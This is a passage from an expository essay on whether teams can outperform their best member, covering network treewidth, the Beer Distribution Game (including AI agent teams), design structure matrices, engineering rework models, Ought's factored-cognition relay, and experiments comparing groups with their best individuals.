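A canal that joined the first and last sluice gates made the keepers' messages longer. If many rings overlap, some keepers may have to consider a large part of the network at once. Computer scientists use treewidth to measure how large that part must be. Treewidth ignores the direction of the links, so it applies to rings whether or not they are feedback loops.

*An Experimental Study of the Treewidth of Real-World Graph Data (Extended Version)* (Maniu, Senellart and Jog, 2019) describes a way to calculate treewidth by removing the parts of a network one at a time. Before removing a part, we join all its remaining neighbours to one another, because whoever deals with that part has to report a result for every combination of its neighbours' settings. The width of an order of removal is the largest number of neighbours that any part had when its turn came. The treewidth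 is the smallest width of any order.

The order in which the team removes parts can greatly change the width. Suppose water temperature affects five parts of the lake that don't affect one another. If the team removes temperature first, someone has to consider all five of its neighbours together, so the width is five. If the team removes the five parts first, each has only temperature as a neighbour, so the width is one.

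Overlapping rings soon make the treewidth large, even when each part has few neighbours. If the managers divide the lake's surface into a ten-by-ten grid, and each square affects only the squares next to it, there are only 180 pairs to study, but the treewidth is 10. With two settings per square, the largest message has about a thousand entries, which is easy for a computer to handle but hard for a person who can relate four variables at a time.

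*Exact or approximate inference in graphical models* (2015) concludes that the number of parts isn't what limits exact analysis, and that people should check the treewidth before settling for an approximation. Maniu and colleagues checked it for 25 real networks. Finding the exact treewidth is NP-hard, so they calculated a range for each network.

| Network | Parts | Links | Treewidth |
|---|---|---|---|
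| US power grid | 4,941 | 6,594 | 10 to 18 |
| Royal family trees | 3,007 | 4,862 | 11 to 24 |
| Biological interactions in yeast | 2,284 | 6,646 | 54 to 255 |
| Facebook | 4,039 | 88,234 | 142 to 247 |

The yeast network has fewer than half as many parts as the power grid and almost the same number of links, yet its treewidth is at least three times as large. If every part had two settings, a width of 54 would require a message with about $1.8 \times 10^{16}$ entries. Even the royal family trees aren't very tree-like, partly because cousins married each other. Maniu and colleagues conclude that the treewidth of real networks is generally too large for methods that depend on it.

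This also happens outside their examples. *Phase Transition of Tractability in Constraint Satisfaction and Bayesian Network Inference* (2012) cites a result that in random networks with enough links per part, the treewidth almost always grows in proportion to the number of parts. If such a network is ten times as large, somebody has to consider about ten times as many parts together.

*Complexity of Inference in Graphical Models* (Chandrasekaran, Srebro and Harsha, 2012) examines the related problem of working out how likely each part is to be in each state. It proves, on two assumptions that mathematicians considered plausible, that low treewidth is the only restriction on a network's shape that guarantees an efficient exact method. This result concerns methods that have to work whatever the pair tables contain, so tables of a special kind can still make a problem easy, as with the wedding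 guests who only have friends.

The team can also divide up only part of a network. Other researchers have observed that complex networks tend to have a dense core surrounded by a fringe that is nearly a tree. A team could deal with the fringe by passing short messages and then concentrate on the core. When Maniu and colleagues split up networks of roads, public transport and power lines in this way, the core sometimes had as little as 10% of the original links. For social networks, joining up neighbours could add so many links that the core became far larger than the original network.

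### Four people who can't talk

A loop can cause trouble even if it contains only a few people. Sterman (1987), in *Modeling Managerial Behavior*, reported an experiment with the Beer Distribution Game, which the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had used in teaching for nearly three decades. (The journal *Management Science* published the paper in 1989.)

Four players run a retailer, a wholesaler, a distributor and a factory. Each week, the retailer sells beer to customers and orders more from the wholesaler, who orders from the distributor, who orders from the factory. Orders and deliveries take several weeks, or longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs a player 50 cents a week, and each case the player owes a customer but can't yet supply costs a dollar a week. Each player puts a dollar into a pot, which goes to the team with the lowest total costs.

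Players are not allowed to talk to one another, and only the retailer sees what customers order. Customers buy four cases a week at first and eight from week 5 onwards, and nothing else changes. The players expect the game to last 50 weeks, but the organisers stop it after about 36 so that nobody can plan for the end.

Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records. Their 44 players included students and senior executives. On average, they turned a single modest increase in demand into a large wave.

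| | Customers | Retailer | Wholesaler | Distributor | Factory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest weekly order, in cases | 8 | 15 | 19 | 27 | 32 |
| Week of highest order | 5 | 16 | 16 | 21 | 20 |

The teams ran out of beer, ordered far too much, and then had to store it. Their average cost was $2,028. The system is too complicated to calculate the lowest possible cost, so Sterman used a computer to find the best version of a simple ordering rule that used only the information the players had. With that rule, the cost was $204, about a tenth as much, and the true minimum may be lower. The games he left out tended to be slightly worse than those he kept, so the players overall probably did a little worse than these figures suggest.

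The main cause was that players paid too little attention to beer they had ordered but not yet received. Sterman compares this to a hungry diner who orders another meal every time the waiter passes, because the first one hasn't arrived. He estimated how much weight each player gave to outstanding orders, from 0 (forgetting them) to 1 (taking full account of them). The average was 0.34, and only five players scored above two-thirds.

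The factory manager on a team called Grizzly ignored beer that was already on order. Each week this player ordered about two-thirds of the beer needed to fill the gap in stock, and did so for three weeks before any of it arrived. Orders reached 50 cases a week and stock later reached 69. The factory manager on another team, Suds, faced an even bigger surge in orders from the distributor but took full account of the beer already on its way. This player's orders varied less than the distributor's, so one person with a good ordering rule can reduce swings that others cause.

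Most players didn't realise they had caused the wave. When Sterman asked them afterwards to draw what customers had ordered, most drew a steep rise followed by a collapse, with peaks of 12 to 40 cases. Some refused to believe the real figures. Many thought better forecasts of demand would have helped. Sterman agrees they probably would have, but even a perfect forecast wouldn't stop a manager who forgets outstanding orders from ordering too much.

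As in pairwise decomposition, each player in the game deals only with a neighbour on either side. But the game leaves out integration, the step in which a team combines its findings into an answer about the whole system. Players weren't allowed to pass on messages like the sluice keepers' totals, so the game shows what happens when people who each manage one part don't combine what they know. It can't show that combining would fail. The computer's rule did well with no more information than the players had, but Sterman chose its settings by simulating the whole chain. It may therefore take a person or program with a view of the whole to design good local rules, even if each player can then follow them without that view.

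*Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) describes an experiment by Rachel Croson and Karen Donohue in which some teams could see everybody's stock. Sharing this information reduced the swings in orders but didn't eliminate them.

Teams of AI agents also played the game in *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026). Their orders grew more variable towards the factory, as human players' orders do, but varied much less overall, and sharing information reduced the variation. In *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026) compared AI teams with more than 100 students. Agents running on a small model, Qwen-3 4B, had costs 77% lower than the students', even when each agent saw only its own part of the chain. So dividing the work this way doesn't by itself make costs as high as the students'.

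Telling every agent what customers had ordered that week reduced costs by 7% to 38%, depending on the model. But the more advanced models did worse when given five weeks of past demand and an analysis of it than when given only that week's orders.

Judging the agents by their average overstates their reliability. When Long and colleagues ran the same game thirty times with the same customer demand, Qwen's most expensive run cost 80% more than its average. The differences between runs were small for the retailer and much larger for the distributor and factory. They also grew over the weeks, because an unusual order in one week changed the stock and backlogs that every later decision depended on.

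Long and colleagues tried to fix this by generating 10 or 100 answers for each decision and taking the most common one, but it didn't help. They think the model lacked a stable policy for managing stock, and often overreacted to backlogs or forgot about beer that was on its way, so further answers repeated the same mistakes. Taking the most common answer can remove random errors, but not a misunderstanding that affects most of the answers.

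### Would one person have done better?

The beer game went badly, but a team's failure doesn't show that its best member would have succeeded. Someone who believes in the best-member limit might blame the result on nobody seeing the whole chain, and so expect that one capable person in charge of all four businesses would have done much better. However, there is some evidence that people also misjudge feedback when they work alone.

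Sterman had already tested this in a different setting in *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*. Each participant alone decided how much to invest in a simple simulated economy, with perfect information and unlimited time. They still produced large cycles of boom and bust, although nothing outside the economy was fluctuating. They underestimated the delay between making an investment and seeing its effect, and they forgot about investments they had already started. The ordering rule that described the beer players also explained 85% of the variation in these participants' decisions.

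The people in the investment experiment had several advantages over the beer players, including a view of the whole system, but they also forgot what was already on its way. The division of roles therefore can't be the only reason the beer teams did badly. The comparison is imperfect, because an economy and a chain of beer suppliers are different tasks.

To test the best-member limit, experimenters would have to give some people all four roles in the beer game, with access to every record, and compare the best of them with teams that were allowed to talk. Teams and individuals would need the same amount of time to settle on an ordering rule. Sterman's teams had no such time and were not allowed to talk, and his solo investors played a different game.

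## Who divides the problem, and who puts the answers together?

The computer that beat the beer players could simulate the whole chain, while each player saw only one part of it. The sluice keepers' sums are simple, but they also depended on someone with a wider view, who noticed that the gates form a chain and worked out what the keepers should tell one another. Similarly, someone had to list the lake's twenty parts before the managers could study them in pairs. If that person had left out water temperature, even careful work on the other pairs would not have added it.

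Those who think a team can't be more capable than its best member can reasonably argue that if dividing a problem well takes as much insight as solving it, the team can get no further than whoever divides it. The same limit applies to whoever combines the findings, if that takes more than arithmetic. Opponents of this view therefore have to show that dividing a problem can be easier than solving it, or that a team can do the dividing together.

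### Sorting out who needs what

Thousands of engineers may make millions of decisions about one car or aircraft, so somebody has to decide who works on what, and in which order. One tool for this is Donald Steward's design structure matrix, which Eppinger, Whitney and colleagues (1993) explain in *A Model-Based Method for Organizing Tasks in Product Development*. Each task has a row and a column, and the marks in its row show which other tasks' results it needs.

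The lake managers could draw up the same kind of table for the order in which to forecast six parts of the lake.

| To forecast this | Fertiliser | Algae | Clarity | Weeds | Oxygen | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser | – | | | | | |
| Algae | × | – | | × | | |
| Clarity | | × | – | | | |
| Weeds | | | × | – | | |
| Oxygen | | × | | | – | |
| Trout | | | | × | × | – |

Anyone forecasting the weeds, for example, needs to know how clear the water is. A mark below the diagonal is harmless because the team will already have the result it needs, but one above the diagonal means someone needs a result that doesn't exist yet. The only mark above the diagonal here is in the row for algae, which compete with weeds for nutrients.

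The managers might have started by listing the parts alphabetically, which puts three marks above the diagonal. They can find the better order as follows.

1. Find a part that needs nothing, or needs only parts already in the order, and put it next. Fertiliser goes first.
2. If there is no such part, pick any that remains and trace what it needs. Trout need oxygen, oxygen needs algae, algae need weeds, weeds need clarity, and clarity needs algae again. The trail has returned to algae, so algae, weeds and clarity form a block that depends on itself in a circle. Treat the block as one part from now on.
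3. Repeat until every part has a place. The block comes after fertiliser, then oxygen, then trout.

Nobody needs to understand lakes to sort the table into blocks. Eppinger and colleagues point out that the grouping is unique, so any two people who sort the same table correctly will find the same blocks. Nobody needs to understand the whole lake to fill in the table, either. The person who knows about weeds lists what affects weeds, the person who knows about oxygen lists what affects oxygen, and so on. This is the most direct answer to the argument about whoever divides the problem, because the team works out the division by combining small pieces of knowledge, much as it works out the forecast.

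The answer depends on the marks being right. If nobody realises that weeds affect algae, the mark above the diagonal will be missing, and so will the block. The team will then forecast the algae once and never return to correct the forecast. Eppinger and colleagues write that in large engineering projects, interactions between subsystems are "often poorly understood and are rarely known in advance". Marking every slight influence also causes trouble, because nearly all the tasks end up in one enormous block. Eppinger and colleagues therefore suggest giving each dependence a strength instead of a plain mark.

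A block may be small enough for one person or a close-knit group. Eppinger and colleagues describe projects of five to ten people that succeed because everyone can discuss everything. NASA researchers applied the matrix to a spacecraft antenna with more than 50 interrelated tasks and found a few blocks of 5 to 20 tasks each. A small group might manage a block of 5 tasks, but a block of 20 is harder.

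If a block is too big, its members have to exchange results repeatedly, starting from a guess. The managers might guess how many weeds there will be, use that to forecast the algae, then the clarity, and then the weeds. If the result differs from the guess, they go round again, starting from the new forecast. (If they have written down how each part responds to the others, a computer can do this for them.) Choosing what to guess takes detailed knowledge of the problem, as Eppinger and colleagues admit, so some insight is still needed. But a poor guess often just means extra rounds.

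### The price of going round again

Repeated exchange takes work as well as time. *Identifying Controlling Features of Engineering Design Iteration* (Smith and Eppinger, 1995) gives a simple model of this. Suppose one team designs a car's engine while another designs the bonnet that must fit over it, and each has one unit of work to do. Every change to the engine causes half as much rework on the bonnet, and every change to the bonnet causes 0.4 times as much on the engine.

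| Round | Engine work | Bonnet work |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.08 | 0.1 |
| All rounds, continuing for ever | 1.75 | 1.875 |

In round 2, the engine team does $0.4 \times 1$ because of the bonnet team's first round, and the bonnet team does $0.5 \times 1$ because of the engine team's. In round 3 each team responds to the other's round 2, and so on. If $a$ is the rework that a unit of engine work causes on the bonnet, and $b$ is the rework that a unit of bonnet work causes on the engine, the totals are

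$$\text{engine} = \frac{1+b}{1-ab}, \qquad \text{bonnet} = \frac{1+a}{1-ab}.$$

Rework has raised the total from 2 units of work to 3.625. One person who could design both parts, seeing at once how each affects the other, would avoid the rework and finish in 2 units of time, whereas the two teams finish in 1.875. The teams do 81% more work to save about 6% of the time, which is a good reason to give a block to one person if that person can understand all of it.

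The totals depend heavily on the loop gain $ab$, the product of the two factors, which is 0.2 here. If both factors were 0.9, the loop gain would be 0.81 and the total would be 20 units. When the loop gain reaches 1, the rework stops shrinking and the teams never finish. A person who could hold both designs in mind might still finish, so a badly divided team can be less capable than its best member.

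Larger blocks behave similarly. Smith and Eppinger's example is a camera whose shutter, viewfinder, body and film mechanism all affect one another. Completely redoing the shutter, for instance, means redoing 30% of the work on the viewfinder. After the first few rounds, each round involves about two-thirds as much work as the one before, and the initial four units of work grow to a total of 12.5. If the film team could settle in advance everything the body designers need to know, its later changes would cause them no rework. Removing this dependence, the largest of the twelve, would reduce the total to about 9.3.

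Smith and Eppinger also applied the model to the design of brakes at General Motors. Of more than 100 design parameters, 28 formed a single block. Engineers described how much each parameter in the block depended on the others, and Smith and Eppinger scored a strong dependence as 0.5, a medium one as 0.25 and a weak one as 0.05. They calculated that most of the rework came from two groups of parameters, those that determine how quickly the car stops and those that determine how the brakes heat up and cool down. The engineers already had a simulation for stopping, so they could repeat that work quickly. They had nothing as good for heat and had to run slow physical tests. The brake group later began a substantial research effort to model it.

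Before this, the engineers had thought noise, pulsation and wear were the main causes of repeated redesign. They knew what each parameter needed but hadn't worked out which parts of the block controlled the whole. Someone had to invent the method of calculation, but a person can now use it on brakes without any special insight into them.

This evidence has several weaknesses. Engineers estimated the amounts of rework, and Smith and Eppinger had no data on how long the tasks took. They assume that everyone works on every task in every round, and that the rework factors never change, which they admit is hard to justify from observation. General Motors also had long experience of designing brakes, so the study leaves open whether a team could fill in the matrix reliably for an unfamiliar problem, where a defender of the best-member limit would expect it to fail.

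### Designs that swing back and forth

In the engine example, the work shrinks steadily towards nothing. But teams that respond to one another's last plan can also alternate between the same plans without ever settling. Suppose a battery team and a motor team must share a compartment of 100 litres. Every Monday, each team looks at the other's plan and takes all the space it leaves. If both start with 40 litres, each sees 60 free and plans for 60. The plans now add up to 120, which is too much. The next Monday, each team sees only 40 free and goes back to 40. This cycle repeats for ever, although both teams follow a sensible rule and read each other's plans correctly.

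If the motor team waits for the battery team's new plan before making its own, the problem disappears. The battery team takes 60 litres, the motor team takes the remaining 40, and neither team has any reason to change its plan.

In *Problem-Solving Oscillations in Complex Engineering Projects*, Mihm, Loch and Huchzermeier (2003) present a mathematical model of a large project that people divide into components and then put back together. Even when every component is simple, interactions between them can create many designs that no team can improve by changing only its own component, though better designs exist. Depending on the circumstances, the project's performance may oscillate, or the project may drift towards a poor design.

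The remedies that Mihm and colleagues derive include telling others about changes immediately, passing on preliminary results, and dividing the project into more independent modules. A manager can adopt the first two without knowing how the product works, so a team may make up for a mediocre division of the problem by communicating better. These results come from a model, though, and don't show how often real projects fail in this way.

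Random variation can make things worse. Huberman and Wilkinson (2018), in *Performance Variability and Project Dynamics*, extended Smith and Eppinger's model by letting the rework factors vary at random from week to week. Their invented example is software with three modules. The user interface team would complete 35% of its task in a week if undisturbed, but rework from the other two modules reduces this to 10%. Rework reduces the database team's weekly progress from 40% to 3%.

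In their model, larger projects take longer on average. Once random variation passes a threshold, some projects that would otherwise have finished smoothly take far longer than average. The effect is strongest in projects that would settle slowly even without the variation. Arranging the tasks in modules reduces both the average time and the risk of an extreme delay, so a good division is more valuable when the work is unpredictable.

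### Drawing boundaries where little crosses them

If a project is to have independent modules, someone has to decide where each one begins and ends. *How to partition teams to move fast?*, a written debate between two people on the forum LessWrong, is about whether managers can do this in advance.

One participant thinks managers should draw team boundaries at "low-dimensional interfaces", where few dependencies cross. Changing one part of a design often has subtle effects on others, and the participant thinks people handle these trade-offs best "inside of a single head". A well-placed boundary keeps those trade-offs within one team and stops one team's bad decision from spreading to the rest.

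The sceptic agrees that such boundaries are excellent where they exist but doubts that a manager can find them by thinking hard. The sceptic says the first attempt will fail, and the manager will then push everyone to act as though it had worked. In the sceptic's comic example, a worker has only to make sure that his widgets fit another team's. He is therefore free to install a testing machine that shakes the whole building and to have all the company's rocks taken away, even though the other team's job is to make a big pile of rocks. Teams that believe in their boundaries will also miss solutions that cut across them.

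Where the boundaries between teams go matters a great deal. Suppose the lake's twenty parts form five separate blocks of four, with all 30 links inside the blocks. If a manager who knows nothing about the lake assigns the parts at random to five teams of four, each link has a 3 in 19 chance of falling within a team. On average, about 25 of the 30 links will cross between teams, whereas giving each team one block would leave none crossing. A manager can't try every possibility, because there are about 52 trillion ways to divide twenty parts into groups.

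The two participants eventually agree on a different principle, that communication should be easiest where the problem has the most dependencies. They still disagree about how fixed the arrangement should be. The sceptic compares a good team on an unfamiliar problem to a slime mould, which spreads over everything and then withdraws from where it finds nothing. In the sceptic's view, people should begin by talking to everyone, learn which conversations matter, and avoid decisions that would be hard to reverse if the boundaries turned out to be wrong.

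A commenter on the debate argues that both participants are right, because the problem determines where the good boundaries are. People can discover those boundaries with effort but can't choose them, the commenter says, and they get into trouble when they pick a division and force the work to fit. This seems a fair description of the lake, but it's less true of things people build, as Apollo's wiring showed.

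Good boundaries between teams reduce the need for communication. A hundred people form 4,950 pairs who might need to talk. If they work in ten teams of ten, there are 450 pairs within teams and 45 pairs of teams, or 495 in all. But this helps only if each pair of teams has little to discuss. One of the participants describes the design of the Boeing 777, which reportedly involved up to 240 teams of 40 people. 240 teams form 28,680 pairs. Each team had an integration manager, whose whole job was to track how the team's changes would affect other teams and to call a meeting if they clashed. Alan Mulally, who ran the project, called himself "chief integrator".

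At Boeing, hundreds of people handled integration, rather than one genius at the top. Mulally still thought the project needed a chief, and nobody knows whether the integration managers could have done without one. The participant also wonders whether such a large organisation was efficient.

### Do people usually divide problems badly?

John Wentworth thinks anyone who has worked for a while at a company with more than a dozen people will know how badly people divide problems. He accepts that some problems divide easily. Factories split production into small steps, and competitive markets let firms make interchangeable parts without understanding one another's business. He is concerned with problems, such as making AI systems safe, that break into very many subproblems. If even one subproblem is too big for a person and nobody can divide it without missing something crucial, the whole approach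 fails.

This standard is demanding, much like requiring all 190 of the lake team's findings to be right. But a team can still handle a subproblem that nobody can divide if one member can solve it whole. Wentworth's argument therefore applies only to subproblems that are both indivisible and too big for any one member to solve.

A critic replied that groups obviously accomplish things individuals can't, and gave companies as an example. The critic said that among start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator, a company's value when it is sold or listed on the stock market rises roughly in line with its number of employees. Nearly all of those worth more than $100 million have over 100 employees.

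Wentworth replies that more people do get more done, but he is asking whether they can do it without any one of them having to do a very large piece of the thinking. He also thinks that companies often hire because they are already valuable. He says that most of Google's employees don't work on its search engine, though search brings in nearly all the money, and that Instagram had 13 employees when Facebook bought it for a billion dollars.

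The figures on both sides are people's impressions, but Wentworth is right that growing companies are poor evidence against the best-member limit. A company may be valuable because three people had a brilliant idea, even if the other 300 employees do routine work. Another commenter on the dispute pointed out that big companies must be working on problems that people can divide, since otherwise they would have no reason to hire so many people. So we would see large, successful companies even if most hard problems were impossible to divide.

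Wentworth's evidence has a similar weakness. Office workers notice when a project goes wrong because two departments misunderstood each other, but they are less likely to notice a division of labour that works, since it gives them no problem to discuss.

### Ten minutes at a time

The research organisation Ought ran an experiment from September to November 2018 to look for more direct evidence. It wanted to know whether people can solve hard problems in small, self-contained steps, an idea it calls factored cognition.

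The problems came from Project Euler, a website of puzzles that require both mathematics and programming. In one simple example, the solver must count the ways of writing 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. Each programmer worked on a puzzle for ten minutes, then passed the code and a page of notes to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. This continued until someone found the right answer or the chain ended. Ought expected each puzzle to take one of these programmers 20 to 90 minutes working alone.

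The 103 volunteers started 40 puzzles and solved four. They spent 48 hours in total, or about 72 minutes per puzzle. Fifteen of the puzzles had chains of five people or fewer, so they had little chance of being solved.

One puzzle passed through 41 people, the longest chain in the experiment. They made substantial progress, but a mistake in a single line of code remained at the end, apparently because ten minutes wasn't long enough to understand the program and find the mistake. On another puzzle, the answer after thirteen attempts was wrong by only about a hundred-millionth.

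A player later described opening ten pages of notes with no clear next step and spending the whole turn reading. The same player made the most progress when somebody had left a small, separate job, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Catching up takes a large share of a short turn. If a puzzle needs an hour of fresh work and each player spends eight minutes of a ten-minute turn reading, the team needs thirty players and five hours. If reading takes the whole turn, the team never finishes. Some groups noticed this and spent turns tidying the notes and listing next steps.

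Ought concluded only that inexperienced players are "probably" less efficient in a relay than alone. It hadn't rigorously compared the two, and thought players might improve with practice. The choice of puzzles, the mix of players or the software could also have made the relays less efficient.

In Ought's experiment, nobody was assigned to divide the puzzles, so each player had ten minutes to understand the puzzle, decide how to split it and do some of the work. Most teams failed. But Ought didn't test whether teams would do better if someone had plenty of time to plan the split before handing out the pieces. The players also didn't try the same puzzles alone, so we can't tell whether the four successful teams did better than their best members would have.

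### Dividing a question together

Groups do better when they can talk and the question is easy to divide into parts. Barrera-Lemarchand, Navajas and colleagues (2025) asked people in online chatrooms to estimate quantities they were unlikely to know. Stafford describes the three studies in *The wisdom of deliberative crowds*.

Suppose a group has to estimate the height of the Eiffel Tower. Its members can average their guesses, so that 100, 200 and 300 metres become 200. Or they can agree that a building as tall as the tower would have about a hundred storeys of three metres each, and answer 300, which is closer to the true height of about 330. The researchers named the second method after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who was famous for such estimates.

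In the first study, groups that broke questions down in this way made smaller errors than groups that compared and combined their guesses. But better groups may simply be more inclined to break questions down, so in the second study half of the groups watched a short video telling them to divide the question into smaller ones, and the other half watched one telling them to share their guesses. The groups told to divide the question did better by about a quarter of a standard deviation, so an average group using the Fermi method would beat roughly 60% of the groups that shared guesses.

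In the third study, people used the Fermi method alone, and the average of their answers was worse than the answers of groups that used it together. Part of the benefit therefore seems to come from discussing how to divide the problem, perhaps because someone notices that a colleague's plan leaves something out.

Stafford praises the researchers for publishing their plans and data, but warns that the second study had only 30 groups of four in each condition, which is too few for a difference this small. The studies also compare groups with other groups, or with the average of several people working separately, so they don't show that a group did better than its best member. Estimating a tower's height is also much easier to divide than forecasting a lake, because the number of storeys and the height of each don't affect each other. Still, ordinary people learned from a short video to divide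 a question better than they otherwise would have, and none of them needed to know the answer first.

### Where a good division can come from

A team can work out how to divide a problem by asking each member what their part depends on, as General Motors did for its brakes. This works when members know their own parts well enough to list the connections. They don't need to understand the overall structure, since sorting the list is routine.

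If people don't know how the parts of a problem are connected, they can try a division, see which teams keep having to consult each other, then redraw the boundaries and try again. This works only if a bad boundary shows up quickly, like a click from one dial of Simon's safe, and is easy to change. Programmers can move a function from one file to another in an afternoon. The lake managers may need a season to study one pair, so they could spend years on a poor division before they realised.

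Teams can also inherit a way of dividing a problem. Builders don't have to work out for each new house that plumbing and wiring are separate jobs. When Eppinger and colleagues used General Motors' own records to chart the design tasks for an engine and transmission component in a matrix, the tasks already fell into four tightly linked blocks with few connections between them. Sorting the matrix would have changed it only slightly. They suspect that large firms' procedures may have developed over time without anyone analysing them, which also lets inefficiencies go unnoticed. If so, a firm may have a good division of work that no single person had the insight to design.

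Even if a talented engineer, since retired, organised the work decades ago, today's team can solve a problem that none of its present members could have divided or solved alone. A defender of the best-member limit might say that this engineer was the real best member, and that may be true of some divisions.

An inherited way of dividing a problem helps less as the problem becomes less familiar. The lake managers could borrow a list of parts from ecologists who have studied other lakes, and many of those parts would probably apply. But if a factory warms one bay of their lake, and none of the other lakes had a factory, the list will leave the factory out. Somebody then has to notice that the bay is different. That could be whoever takes the samples there, who needn't be the cleverest person on the team.

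## Experiments comparing human groups with their best members

Neither Ought's relays nor the Fermi-estimate experiments tested whether a team could outperform its best member. In Marjorie Shaw's 1932 experiment, some groups solved a river puzzle that nobody solved alone. This result suggests that a team may be able to solve a harder problem than its members can, but Shaw never tested the members of those groups alone.

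An improvement is to test the same people first alone and then as a group. Teachers can do this easily because their students take tests anyway.

### Students who retake a test together

In a 1989 study by Larry Michaelsen, Warren Watson and Robert Black, students took a course test alone and immediately took it again in groups. The questions were multiple-choice or true-or-false, and both scores counted towards the course grade. Of 222 groups, 215 (97%) outscored their best member. (*Getting Started with Team Learning*, a guide for teachers, gives the figure as 98%.) Unlike many laboratory groups, these had worked together before and had a good reason to try.

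This is strong synergy on an impressive scale, but voting alone could produce much of it. Suppose five students take a test of 50 true-or-false questions, and each has a 70% chance of getting any question right. They score 35 on average, and the best of the five scores about 39. If they make their mistakes independently and the group gives whichever answer most of them chose, it will be right 84% of the time and score about 42. The group beats its best member without any discussion, although it never gets a question right that all five missed. (Students who skipped the same chapter will tend to make the same mistakes, so a real vote would gain less.)

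The quiz that Ann, Ben and Cara took shows how to check for this. The table sorts the quiz questions by how many of the three answered correctly on their own, and compares the group with Ann, the best member.

| Members who were right alone | Questions | Ann right | Group right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Two | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| One | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| None | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 7 | 8 |

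The group gets its extra mark from a question that two members knew, and it solves neither of the two that nobody knew.

Scott Tindale and James Larson argued in *Assembly Bonus Effect or Typical Group Performance?* (1992) that Michaelsen's groups were probably much like this one. They ran computer simulations based on his findings and used some of their own data from similar conditions. On a question-by-question basis, the groups never did as well as the "truth wins" rule predicts. They concluded that Michaelsen's results were typical of ordinary laboratory groups.

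Michaelsen and his colleagues replied that the simulation was wrong, that the new data were too limited to rely on, and that Tindale and Larson had exaggerated how well laboratory groups perform. Tindale and Larson did not change their minds. Later evidence supports at least their distinction between the two ways of scoring. *Explanations of Individual-Group Performance Differences* (Stasson and Bradshaw, 1995) found that groups beat their best member on total score but often failed to match that member on individual questions.

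Michaelsen's student groups earned good total scores, which may be what matters to a teacher. But the total mainly measures whether a group knows more than its best member, which few people deny. The groups were also seeing every question for the second time, and the best member might have improved on a second attempt too. A fairer experiment would have some students retake the test alone while others retake it in groups.

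Even on a total score, groups don't always beat their best member. *When none of us perform better than all of us together* (Meslec, 2014) describes 333 students who ranked 15 items by their importance for survival, first alone and then in groups of about four. The experiment measured how far each group exceeded its best member. Groups that chose their own way of deciding averaged −2.47 and −1.36 in two conditions, so on average they fell short. Groups that learned from an analogy to identify their best member averaged 3.05. Scores varied widely within every condition, with standard deviations of about 9 or 10, so the instruction made groups more likely to beat their best member but didn't guarantee it.

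On ranking tasks, a group can also do better than all its members simply by averaging their answers. If an item belongs in fifth place, and one student puts it third and another eighth, the average of 5.5 is closer than either answer. The errors partly cancel, but neither student has learned why the item belongs there.

### Breaking a code in fewer turns

The psychologist Patrick Laughlin compared groups with the best of an equal number of people working alone. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction*, groups of four did only as well as the second-best of four individuals at finding correct hypotheses, though they matched the best at rejecting implausible ones. Groups did better in his later experiments, which used a different kind of problem.

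In a letters-to-numbers problem, the letters A to J stand for the digits 0 to 9 in an unknown order. On each turn, the solver chooses a sum written in letters, such as A + B, and receives the answer in letters. The solver then guesses part of the code and learns whether the guess is right. The solver tries to work out the whole code, one of 3,628,800 possibilities, in as few turns as possible.

Some sums are much more informative than others. If A + B gives CF, then C must be 1, because two different digits add up to 17 at most. It's better to ask for the sum of all ten letters. The digits 0 to 9 add up to 45, so if the answer is HD, then H is 4 and D is 5.

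In 2006, Laughlin, Erin Hatch, Jonathan Silver and Lee Boh reported an experiment with 760 students. Groups of three, four and five needed fewer turns to solve problems than the best of an equal number of people working alone. *Effort and Performance*, a paper on group decisions, cites a 2002 experiment by Laughlin, Bryan Bonner and Andrew Miner as an example of groups outperforming their most capable members.

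This is better evidence for groups than the course tests are, because nobody knows the code at the start, so the result can't be due to a member who already knew the answer. Using fewer turns saves time, but it also means getting more out of each answer, which would be valuable if every question were an expensive experiment. If an experimenter stopped everyone after the number of turns that the groups typically needed, many of the best individuals would not yet have found the code.

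However, someone who needs two extra turns to solve a code can still solve it. With a notebook and unlimited time, a person could work out what they might learn from each possible sum before choosing one. The experiments therefore show strong synergy under ordinary conditions, but they don't show a group solving a problem its best member could never solve.

The problems also suit groups unusually well. Once somebody suggests adding up all ten letters, the others can see why it works, so the group is unlikely to reject the idea. It's harder to tell which member is right when people are looking for a hidden rule, because several rules may fit the evidence so far.

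### Assigning students to rooms

If dividing a problem helps, groups should gain more on problems with many connected parts. To test this, experimenters need a task they can make more complex without changing anything else about it. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) uses such a task, assigning students to rooms.

Each invented student values each room differently, and the aim is to maximise the total value. Some pairs of students must be neighbours or may not share a room, and each violation of these constraints loses 100 points. An easy version has six students, four rooms and two constraints, and a hard one has 18 students, eight rooms and 18 constraints. Ignoring the constraints, there are $4^6 = 4{,}096$ ways to fill the rooms in the easy version and $8^{18}$, or about 18 million billion, in the hard one. The experimenters ranked the versions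 by how much work a computer had to do to find the best answer.

Each of these constraints involves two students, like the pairs in the lake, but moving a student to satisfy one constraint may break another.

In the first phase of the experiment, 1,200 people recruited online each did five room problems alone and took a test of how well they could read emotions. In the second phase, 828 of them returned to do five new problems, with up to ten minutes for each. The experimenters put 591 of these people into groups of three, and the other 237 worked alone. Group members could send one another text messages and move different students at the same time.

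The experimenters compared the groups with nominal groups, each made up of three people who had worked alone and had similar levels of skill and sensitivity to emotion. They used results from the earlier phase to choose the "best" individual in each nominal group, as a manager would have to do when assigning work. They did this separately for score, speed and efficiency (score divided by time taken).

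| Measure | Compared with | Groups on the easiest problem | Groups on the hardest problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of solution | Highest-scoring individual | Slightly worse | Slightly worse |
| Speed | Fastest individual | Slower | About as fast |
| Efficiency | Most efficient individual | Less efficient | More efficient |

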